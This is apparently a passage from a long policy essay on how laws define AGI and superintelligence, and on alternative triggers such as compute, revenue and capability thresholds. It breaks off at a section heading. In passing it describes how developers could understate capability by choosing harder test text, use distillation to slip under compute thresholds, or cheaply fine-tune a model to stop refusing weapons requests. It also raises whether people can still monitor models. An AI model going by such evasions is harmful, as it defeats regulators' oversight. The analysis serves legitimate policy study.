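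The order shouldn't change any company's duties yet, because those come from statutes that still refer to artificial intelligence. But it told Trump's science adviser to propose a definition of SI for legislation within 60 days, and to assess whether that definition should replace the statutory definition of AI. The definition must reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*.

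A definition tied to the frontier could be much narrower than the one in the order. For example, a statute might forbid employers to use AI that discriminates against job applicants. If Congress replaced "AI" with "SI" and defined SI as the most advanced systems of the day, an employer could keep using an old, simple program that rejected women. A newer program might be illegal only until a competitor released something better.

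In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the meaning of "superintelligence" still caused confusion and that some agencies still used "AI". A court would also struggle to interpret a later statute that used the word without defining it. Judges looking up its ordinary meaning could once have found something far beyond human ability, but they would now also find official documents that use it for spam filters.

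### An accord and a dialogue

On the day he signed the executive order, Trump and six technology companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and, according to AP, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies signed by name, so it is clear who made the promise, but the auditors need a definition of "Super Intelligence" to know what to examine. If the accord uses the term as the executive order does, they should examine everything, including Google's spam filter, whereas under Bostrom's definition they may have nothing to examine yet.

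Washington had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China four days earlier. Beijing called the same talks an AI dialogue, Reuters reported. The different names do no harm while the two governments are only talking, and each may just prefer its own. But if they agreed to warn each other about serious accidents involving "superintelligence", American officials following the executive order might report a self-driving car crash, while Chinese officials following the technical meaning might report nothing for years. The Americans could then accuse them of breaking the agreement.

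### Limits relative to people

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under their proposal, a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

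To measure progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In a text of N words, let p_i be the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p_i).

A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so a lower number is better. (In practice, models usually predict pieces of words.)

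This partly answers the lawyer's objection, because a developer can calculate perplexity throughout training and stop before it falls to a limit.

Perplexity is still only a proxy for what people worry about. It depends on the text, so a company could make its model look less capable by choosing a harder text. Two models could predict text equally well even if only one had later been trained to hack. Perplexity also would not reflect the software around a model, which made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI wants limits *relative to people*, but a person's perplexity is hard to determine because people don't normally assign a probability to every possible next word.

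Altman and Brockman suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That may be a better test of danger than perplexity, and the two tests could give different results, because people might be able to monitor one model but not another with the same perplexity. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

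### Whether "superintelligence" is clearer than "AGI"

The table compares the texts that define or describe a kind of system.

| Text | Wording | Consequence | Who decides | A system it wrongly covers or misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026 | AGI, with no definition | Officials study it and make policy | The committee | Literally misses, in its first duty, any system that already exists |
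| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Superintelligence: autonomous, at least equal to humans in most domains, might escape control | Officials advise Congress; company duties depend on compute | Secretary of Energy and Congress | Misses a biology tool trained with little compute |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Superintelligence: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range, or could disempower humanity | Ban, with prison sentences | A new department, then the courts | Covers the costly worker |
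| Sanders and Casar's press release | Superintelligence: exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | The same | The same | Misses the hacker, unless the precursor list covers it |
| Trump's executive order | Super Intelligence: the same as AI | Agencies change their wording | The agencies | Covers a number-plate reader |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Superintelligence, measured relative to people | Limits that companies would agree on | Not stated | Could miss a poor predictor of text that hacks well |

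"Superintelligence" could in principle be a clearer term than "AGI". Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human, argues that there is no single "human level", because people's abilities vary widely and a machine can be far ahead of them in one skill and behind in another. He defines superintelligence as a system that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms even collective human expertise. This definition avoids having to choose between the median worker and the 99th percentile as the benchmark, because it compares the machine with all people combined.

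A regulator would still have to make most of the other choices, such as which domains to list and whether two hundred agents count as one system. Grading the tests might also be harder than for AGI, because the examiners would be judging work that no human expert could do.

The bills don't use this high standard. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, a superintelligence need only match humans. Kolt uses the word for AI agents that can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, which is nearly how OpenAI defines AGI. A highly autonomous system might outperform people at most cognitive and economically valuable work but still be worse than the best experts at much of it. It would probably be AGI to OpenAI and superintelligence to Kolt, but Aguirre would consider it neither superintelligence nor "full" AGI.

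Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the standard for superintelligence is low, the word is another name for AGI and has the same problems. A high standard spares the regulator from deciding which human to compare the machine with, but it makes the law much less useful as a safeguard. A law that applied only to machines more capable than all of humanity would leave the hacker, the biology tool and the research group legal, even though all three could do great damage.

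## Laws that use other triggers

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models. A company's duties under these laws depend on a written description of a general-purpose model, the amount of computation used to train it, or the developer's revenue, not on whether the model counts as AGI, strong AI or superintelligence. A company can usually check these criteria before release, which removes much of the ambiguity. But a clear trigger can still cover the wrong systems, as the old American export limits on computers did.

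### The EU's general-purpose AI models

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products. The definition applies regardless of how the company sells the model, but it excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and haven't reached the market.

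Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one doesn't compare the model with a person. But its wording is otherwise no more precise. A regulator would have as much trouble applying "significant" and "competently" as applying "satisfactory" in the main ISO/IEC definition of AGI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies criteria they can measure, because the Commission decided that it couldn't draw up a precise list of tasks that such a model must be able to do. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Language matters because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose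 AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute when the guidelines appeared, and another 126 that might have been.

The Commission first proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. It raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from non-commercial groups that had trained them only for research, and it didn't think the Act should cover such models. So although the threshold is exact, the Commission chose it by first judging which models the law should cover.

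A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP can still fall outside the definition. For example, a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP can generate text, but it isn't a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold can count if it is exceptionally general. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company with an unusual model still has to argue about what "significant generality" means. Most companies probably won't need to.

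Companies that provide these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these duties have applied since August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but not these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

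### The presumption of systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to judge, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

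A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing-power threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power before they start training, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance, but they could not estimate in the same way whether a model will be AGI.

Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which a company can try to rebut, for example with test results showing that its model is well behind the best ones. The company has to supply the evidence and carry out the extra duties while it waits for an answer. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission disregards them when deciding whether a model is dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The company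 can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission says "most advanced" doesn't refer to any fixed level of ability. A company that notified the Commission of a mediocre model in 2027 might successfully argue that it wasn't among the most advanced, even though the same argument would have failed for that model in 2025. Experts' standards for AGI also shift, but here companies can go by the compute threshold until the Commission changes it.

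### Working out the compute

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually words or parts of words. For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

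A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is ninety times the threshold for a general-purpose model but just under the one for systemic risk. The company could check the figure using the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. If it used 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and averaging half that speed, training would take about 21 days.

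Small changes would push this model over the threshold. It would cross if it were trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, or if the company used another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for fine-tuning, which also counts towards the total. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 might have used between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. Most real models won't be this close to the limit, but a company that wants to avoid the extra duties can aim to stay just below it.

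Under the formula, a bigger model doesn't always take more compute. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which puts it below the threshold for a general-purpose model. Another has 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text, so it took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and is above the threshold.

### California and New York

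California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies that train frontier models must publish information about each new one and report serious safety incidents. Companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year have further duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

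California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to meet the EU's extra duties unless it rebutted that presumption, but the model wouldn't be a frontier model in California. Both thresholds can be reasonable, since each legislature can decide how many companies it wants to supervise.

Revenue is even easier to check than compute, and a revenue threshold spares small firms paperwork they can't afford. But revenue doesn't measure what a company's model can do. A new laboratory with $3 billion from investors and nothing on sale would have no revenue, so it would escape the further duties even if it had trained the most dangerous model in the world.

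### How other jurisdictions define general-purpose AI

Most other governments haven't set a number. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals from places with no frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, India and Japan. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none.

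Fifteen of those seventeen define the class by describing it or by naming the kind of content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a compute threshold and allow officials to designate a model. Over two-thirds of the 52 definitions don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Under most of these texts, a developer has to decide whether a description fits its model, much as it would under a definition of AGI.

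Schwab and colleagues also found that only five of the twenty binding instruments defined the class, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones. They conclude that governments are most precise where precision has the fewest consequences. That fits the count, but a binding rule doesn't always need the definition. Brazil's rules on synthetic election material, for instance, apply to whoever distributes it, so a campaign that posts a fake video of its opponent can understand its duty without knowing whether a general-purpose model made the video. The missing definitions matter more for duties on the companies that build models, but the study found hardly any binding duties of that kind outside the EU and South Korea.

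The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the world. They also took some of the features they looked for from the EU AI Act, so it isn't surprising that the EU's definitions had the most. The study doesn't cover the United States or China, where most leading developers are.

### What a compute threshold gets wrong

Compute has advantages besides being easy to estimate in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that outsiders can verify compute without seeing trade secrets, and that it tends to rise with a model's abilities and cost. But they also say the link between compute and ability has weakened.

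Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put relatively more effort into the later stages of training, when a model practises solving problems. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

A company can also pass abilities from a large model to a small one through *distillation*, which means training the small model (the "student") on the output of the large one (the "parent"). Suppose the parent has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which took about 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company uses the parent to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains a student with 20 billion parameters on this text and nine trillion other tokens.

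| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Writing the parent's text | 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| **Total that counts** | | **2.2 × 10^24** |

The student model's compute is less than a quarter of the threshold. The developer must count the compute used to generate the text if it keeps the text private, but the European Commission doesn't require it to count the compute used to train the parent model. The student probably won't have all of the parent's capabilities, but it might have the ones that worry people. The Commission could still designate the student, but only after someone noticed those capabilities.

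Counting the parent's training would cause the opposite error. A tiny model that answers questions about washing machines would be far above the threshold if a large model had written its training text. Its provider would then have to persuade the Commission that the model was harmless.

Thresholds based on training compute also leave out compute used after training, even though a model can often do better by reasoning for longer before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness at maximum effort than at low effort. A training threshold applies in the same way whether a customer pays for a few seconds of reasoning or a week of it.

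Changing an existing model may take very little compute too. A firm that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it, and the guidelines count a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. This rightly keeps a firm that teaches a model Finnish on a small budget from inheriting all the developer's duties. But it could also exempt a firm that trains a model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons, which might take less than a thousandth of the original compute.

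A compute threshold can also cover large models that aren't dangerous. The EU's rules handle this better than a compute threshold alone would. A weather model isn't a general-purpose model, however much compute it uses, and the provider of a large but mediocre chatbot can try to rebut the presumption. California's definition of a frontier model provides no similar way to argue that a particular foundation model is harmless.

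### Which way to move the number

Every compute threshold goes out of date, and the EU's may already have done so. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that the figure reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. The Commission hadn't committed to one, but it had made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

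The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which is much quicker than passing a new law. Whether it should raise or lower the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models, and for that purpose it has to rise as companies train larger models. But if the EU wants to cover every model capable of a particular kind of harm, the threshold should fall, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026.

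The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the number. That approach is risky because a model that was at the frontier in 2023 doesn't become less able to help a criminal when better models appear, though defenders may have had time to prepare for it.

### Thresholds based on capabilities

A *capability threshold* is defined by the dangerous ability itself rather than by a proxy. The best-known examples come from companies' own safety policies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, using suitable tools but no human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets.

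Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could significantly help more capable groups make new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

None of these levels requires a model to be good at most human work, so OpenAI's could cover the hacker in the earlier example, and Anthropic's could cover the biology tool.

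The wording still leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI has to decide how many systems are "many" and how good their defences must be. Anthropic has to decide how much help is significant, and it can't measure this directly, because nobody would let volunteers try to make a real weapon with a model's help. Testers have to use substitutes, such as written questions or harmless laboratory tasks, and estimate from those how much the model would help with a real weapon. Two careful teams could disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached the level.

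The company that built the model also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test some models before release, but Schwab and colleagues note that developers allow this voluntarily, and that evaluators complain of inconsistent access and of having days instead of weeks to do the work.

A legislature could write thresholds like these into law, but few have tried. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 90 concerned how people use AI and only 24 concerned what a system can do. About a fifth of those 24 were legally binding, and none of the 127 set a level of ability at which the ban would begin. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to explain how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Compute and revenue determine which companies must do this, but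 each company decides which abilities are too dangerous.

### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Clear in advance? | Fit to the harm | Cost of checking | Ease of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI", undefined | No | Poor, because it misses narrow but dangerous systems | High, and experts may still disagree | Hard to control, because the meaning can shift without a decision by the legislature |
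| Written description of a general-purpose model | Usually, but not for unusual models | Poor, because it covers many harmless models | Low for most models | Slow for the law, quicker for guidelines |
| Training compute | Yes, except near the threshold | Moderate, and weaker as methods improve | Low | Easy if an agency can change the number |
| Revenue | Yes | Very poor | Very low | Easy to rewrite, but the legislature usually has to act |
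| Designation by officials | No | Good if officials know about the model | High for each model | Very easy |
| Capability threshold | No, only after testing | Best, if the tests are good | High | Slow, because new tests take time to develop |

The ratings are judgements about typical laws, and a badly drafted compute threshold could easily be worse than a well-drafted description. Undefined "AGI" rates poorly in every column. Each of the other triggers has at least one advantage, but those that fit the harm best are also the most expensive to check and the hardest for a company to predict.

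### A cheap filter followed by tests

One way to deal with this is to use two triggers in turn. The law could first use compute to identify models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny, and then have people test those models for dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable metric for the first step. Heim also co-wrote the later study for the Joint Research Centre, so the two publications aren't independent support for the idea.

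The main argument for combining them is cost. A regulator couldn't test hundreds of models thoroughly, but it might manage twenty. The developers of those twenty would know before training that they had to prepare for tests, and everyone else could ignore the law. If the filter covered a harmless model by mistake, its developer would face some testing rather than a ban. The EU's system already works partly like this, since a company whose model is above the threshold must evaluate it and can present evidence that the model isn't among the most advanced.

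The biggest weakness is that nobody tests the models that the filter misses. Suppose the filter covers 90% of dangerous models and the tests recognise 80% of those. Together they find 72% of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.8), and better tests could raise that to at most 90%. Lowering the threshold would help, but the regulator would then have more models to test and probably less time for each.

The tests also come late, because a model can already be dangerous when its training ends, and someone might steal it before the testers finish. The testers may miss an ability that a customer with better software would find a month after release. As with a legal test of AGI, the developer has a reason to want a low score.

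The parliament in the earlier example wanted a warning about the hacker, the biology tool and the research group of two hundred agents. The EU's rules would cover the hacker, which is a broad model, and would impose extra duties if its training had taken enough compute. If all the agents in the research group ran on one large model, that model's provider would have duties, but if each ran on its own small, specialised model, perhaps nobody would. The rules wouldn't cover the biology tool, however much compute its training took, because it can do only one thing and so isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission couldn't designate it as a systemic risk either, since under the Act only general-purpose models can have systemic risk.

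A legislature could add a separate filter for tools like that. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This would probably have covered a large enough biology tool, whether or not it was general. It would also have covered harmless tools for designing medicines, and helped only with a danger the drafters had already thought of.

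## Whether to standardise the terms, keep them for public debate or drop them

The EU, California and New York regulate the most capable models without using "AGI" as a trigger, so lawmakers can evidently manage without the term. Some researchers still want a single agreed definition, others would keep the term for public debate but leave it out of clauses that create duties, and others would stop using it.

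### Agreeing on one definition

Several groups have written definitions that others could adopt. The ISO/IEC standard has one, *A Definition of AGI* offers a score out of a hundred, and Morris and colleagues modelled their levels of AGI partly on the car industry's levels of driving automation. The car levels are an encouraging precedent because a professional body of engineers wrote them and many regulators now use them. But they measure how much of a single activity, driving, a car does by itself, and there is no agreed list of activities for AGI.

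A standard also binds nobody until a law or contract adopts it. ISO/IEC published their definition in 2022, but four years later Huang and Brockman could still say, without specifying any definition, that AGI had arrived.

If a legislature adopted a standard, it would have to decide who could revise it. A law that cited the 2022 edition would be clear but would go out of date. If the law cited "the latest edition", a committee that included employees of the companies concerned could change what counted as a crime without a vote in parliament. It would be better for an agency to accept or reject each new edition, much as the European Commission can change its compute threshold. But agencies in different countries might accept different editions, and the definition would then vary between countries.

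A universal definition would remove the ambiguity, but the term would still be a poor fit for law because it would leave out the biology tool. In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas distinguishes three reasons for defining advanced AI: to build it, to study its effects on society and to regulate it. A definition used for regulation has to let a company's lawyer determine whether a system meets it, while researchers can use one that describes a distant ambition. Maas warns that good legal categories are hard to choose while a technology is new and hard to change once laws depend on them.

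A shared definition would be more useful in surveys. If every survey of AI researchers used the same wording, readers could compare the predicted dates, and agreeing on the wording would not require legal authority.

### Keeping the terms for public debate

Maas comes closest to the view that "AGI" belongs in debate but not in operative clauses. He points out that the public already knows terms like "AGI" and that the leading laboratories use them. The terms also don't depend on a particular engineering method, and they draw attention to future systems, so that governments don't merely react to each new release.

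His most interesting reason is that the terms let the public judge laboratories' stated goals. Even people who doubt that AGI is possible can do this, just as residents can object to a developer's plan for a hundred-storey tower even if they think he will never raise the money.

Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* compared the talk of AGI around the launch of GPT-6 Astra with the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI has its own test of such work, GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, but the launch announcement and system card gave no GDPval score for Astra. The newsletter concedes that a high score wouldn't have proved that Astra was AGI and that a missing one doesn't disprove it. Still, it could make this comparison only because OpenAI had publicly committed itself to a definition.

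Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, fears that companies will escape this kind of scrutiny if they stop using the term "AGI". In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025), he compares them to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is a drug. The comparison works well in public debate but less well in law. Drug laws list the banned substances, including cocaine, so courts don't have to argue about what a drug is. A legislature that followed their example would list dangerous capabilities and wouldn't need the term "AGI".

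Public debate about AGI also has drawbacks. Maas notes that officials may put off acting on something that sounds speculative. They may also come to see AGI as inevitable and discuss how to prepare for it without asking whether anyone should build it.

He thinks "general-purpose AI system" or "foundation model" will often suit regulation better. Such systems already exist, policymakers already use the terms, and neither term sets an upper limit on ability. The terms also fit an industry in which one company trains a model and another builds a product on it. If a school buys a tutoring program built on another company's model, a law can give the model's developer and the program's seller separate duties.

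These terms describe how broad a system's abilities are, not how dangerous it is, so a law that used them would need a second criterion to identify the dangerous systems, as the EU's law does.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill largely keeps its vague word, "superintelligence", out of the duties it places on companies. But courts sometimes use a statute's preamble to interpret its duties, so a word in the preamble can affect those duties even if it doesn't appear in the operative clauses. A drafter could prevent this by stating in the statute that no duty depends on whether a system is AGI.

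### Dropping the terms

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make the fullest case against the word. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse:

- People who share a word wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't show a claim to be false.
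- Researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- Money or luck makes a goal popular when its merits don't.
- The promise of a general tool lets its makers postpone deciding what it is for.
- Most communities and academic disciplines have no say in the goals.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. The paper isn't about statutes, but its advice to be specific suits legal duties well. For an AI system that can hack software, for example, "a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws" is a far better description than "AGI".

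They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They accept that the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps, and they can't rule out that others will do better. But they object that many people like AGI as a goal because it unites the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word would keep its utopian and frightening associations however carefully someone defined it. Those associations are a good reason to avoid the word in a press release, but a weaker objection to a statutory definition, because judges can apply one that differs from popular usage. If the field needs an overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as open to dispute as AGI.

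Some heads of AI companies have also criticised the term "AGI". Goldman reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic dislikes it and has said that "powerful AI" could arrive by 2027. A law that used "powerful AI" would still need to define it, because "powerful" is a matter of degree.

Sam Altman's remarks are harder to reconcile. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The same month he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, and said he preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress, each of which somebody would call AGI. Newsio reports that in August he told CNBC the term was "not a super useful term", partly because companies define it differently.

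A year later he told TIME that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), the ability to invent new things is especially close to what he means by AGI, though the Charter doesn't mention invention. Within days he apparently called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The source for that remark, Hermes's *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026), deserves less trust than the interview because it is a post on a blog that seems to be written by a bot.

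Altman can think the word is sloppy and still have his own meaning for it without contradicting himself, but his listeners can't easily tell what would prove his forecast wrong. His company's behaviour suggests that criticism alone won't make the word disappear. Goldman described Silicon Valley's retreat from AGI talk in August 2025, but thirteen months later OpenAI's president was welcoming reporters to "the AGI era".

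### Whether AGI is an essentially contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested" for concepts that people keep disputing even when they are well informed and reasonable. His examples included art and democracy. Two people may agree on every fact about a country's elections and courts yet disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about equality.

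Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports a disagreement about AGI that looks similar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from much less text and use much less computing power. Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The three could agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, since they give different weight to breadth, efficiency and creativity.

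Gallie set several conditions for an essentially contested concept, and AGI meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits something with a valued achievement | Partly, because some people use it for a danger |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, including breadth, learning and autonomy |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes |
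| The standard can change with circumstances | Yes, as the AI effect shows |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word | Often, though many readers assume there is one meaning |
| All sides look back to a shared original example | Doubtful; the human mind is the obvious candidate, but it isn't artificial |
| Competition between the sides improves the achievement | Unclear; it has at least produced better tests |

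Gallie's last two conditions are meant to distinguish a real dispute about one concept from a confusion between two. "Strong AI" looks like a confusion, because a writer can resolve it by saying whether she means Searle's sense or Kurzweil's. "AGI" is closer to a real dispute in Gallie's sense, at least among people who agree that it is about ability, but it doesn't fit perfectly.

If Gallie's idea applies, more evidence about AI systems will not end the dispute. Bach could accept Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and still object to the amount of text and computing power behind it. But better machines could make the dispute less important. Almost everyone, except those who also require a mind, would presumably count a machine as AGI if it did every job, learned from a few examples and made original discoveries. The dispute is about machines that can do only some of these things, and a law written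 now would have to classify those machines.

A court can decide such a case without ending the wider argument. In 1928 an American customs court had to decide whether Constantin Brancusi's *Bird in Space*, a tall, polished bronze that doesn't look like a bird, was a sculpture and therefore exempt from a 40% duty. The court ruled that it was, without settling what art is. The ruling came about two years after the bronze arrived, and a company that waited that long to hear whether its model was AGI would probably have built several better models by then.

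### Who gains from ambiguity

Several groups could benefit from keeping "AGI" and "superintelligence" vague. A company can tell investors that AGI is close and tell a regulator that its model isn't AGI. A government can announce an AGI programme and count whatever it funds as progress. Campaigners can collect signatures against superintelligence from people who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction, without asking them to agree on which systems to ban. But having a motive doesn't show that any of these groups keeps the words vague on purpose, or that the vagueness gets them what they want.

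In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that the lack of a definition of AGI harms research but benefits investors and companies, because it keeps their promises open. He defines "deep hype" as long-term overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, which is nearly impossible to check now. He analyses statements and documents from leading figures in AGI and finds nine areas of uncertainty, including what AGI means, when it will come and what it will be worth. He points out that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, a record for a private technology start-up, although there was no consensus on what AGI is.

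That shows investors will pay despite the vagueness, not because of it. OpenAI also had a very popular product, which may have mattered more to investors. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nuclear fusion as another technology that always seems just out of reach, yet engineers can say fairly exactly what a working fusion power station would have to do. So long-lived hype doesn't seem to need a vague definition. His theory is also hard to disprove, because he thinks predictions that AGI is near, far, wonderful or catastrophic all sustain the hype.

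Goldman cites a little more direct evidence, a Wired report that people at OpenAI debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could complicate the company's ability to declare AGI. At least one person there apparently saw that precision might hurt the company. But the report only describes a debate, and at the time declaring AGI could still have affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

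By the time Astra was released, the companies had apparently dropped that clause. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays an account of the press briefing at which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that OpenAI might as well use the word for marketing, since it has no downside.

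Vague use of "AGI" has caused problems before. Goldman partly attributes the 2025 retreat from AGI talk to the disappointing launch of GPT-5 after years of grand predictions. When a lot of money depended on the term, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced it with dates. Its ambiguity seems to help with publicity but be expensive in a contract, though these few cases mostly involve one company and can't establish a general rule.

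### Vague words in negotiations

Ambiguity can also help people who want to cooperate. Governments sometimes choose a phrase that each side can read in its own way, because insisting on a definition would prevent talks. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States said it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without saying that it agreed. The wording helped the two governments open relations, although they have continued to disagree about Taiwan.

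This is a good defence of "superintelligence" in the title of the US–China dialogue. But the negotiators would have to define or replace the word before agreeing on duties, and they might then find that each side had wanted to limit different systems.

### Disputes over the replacements

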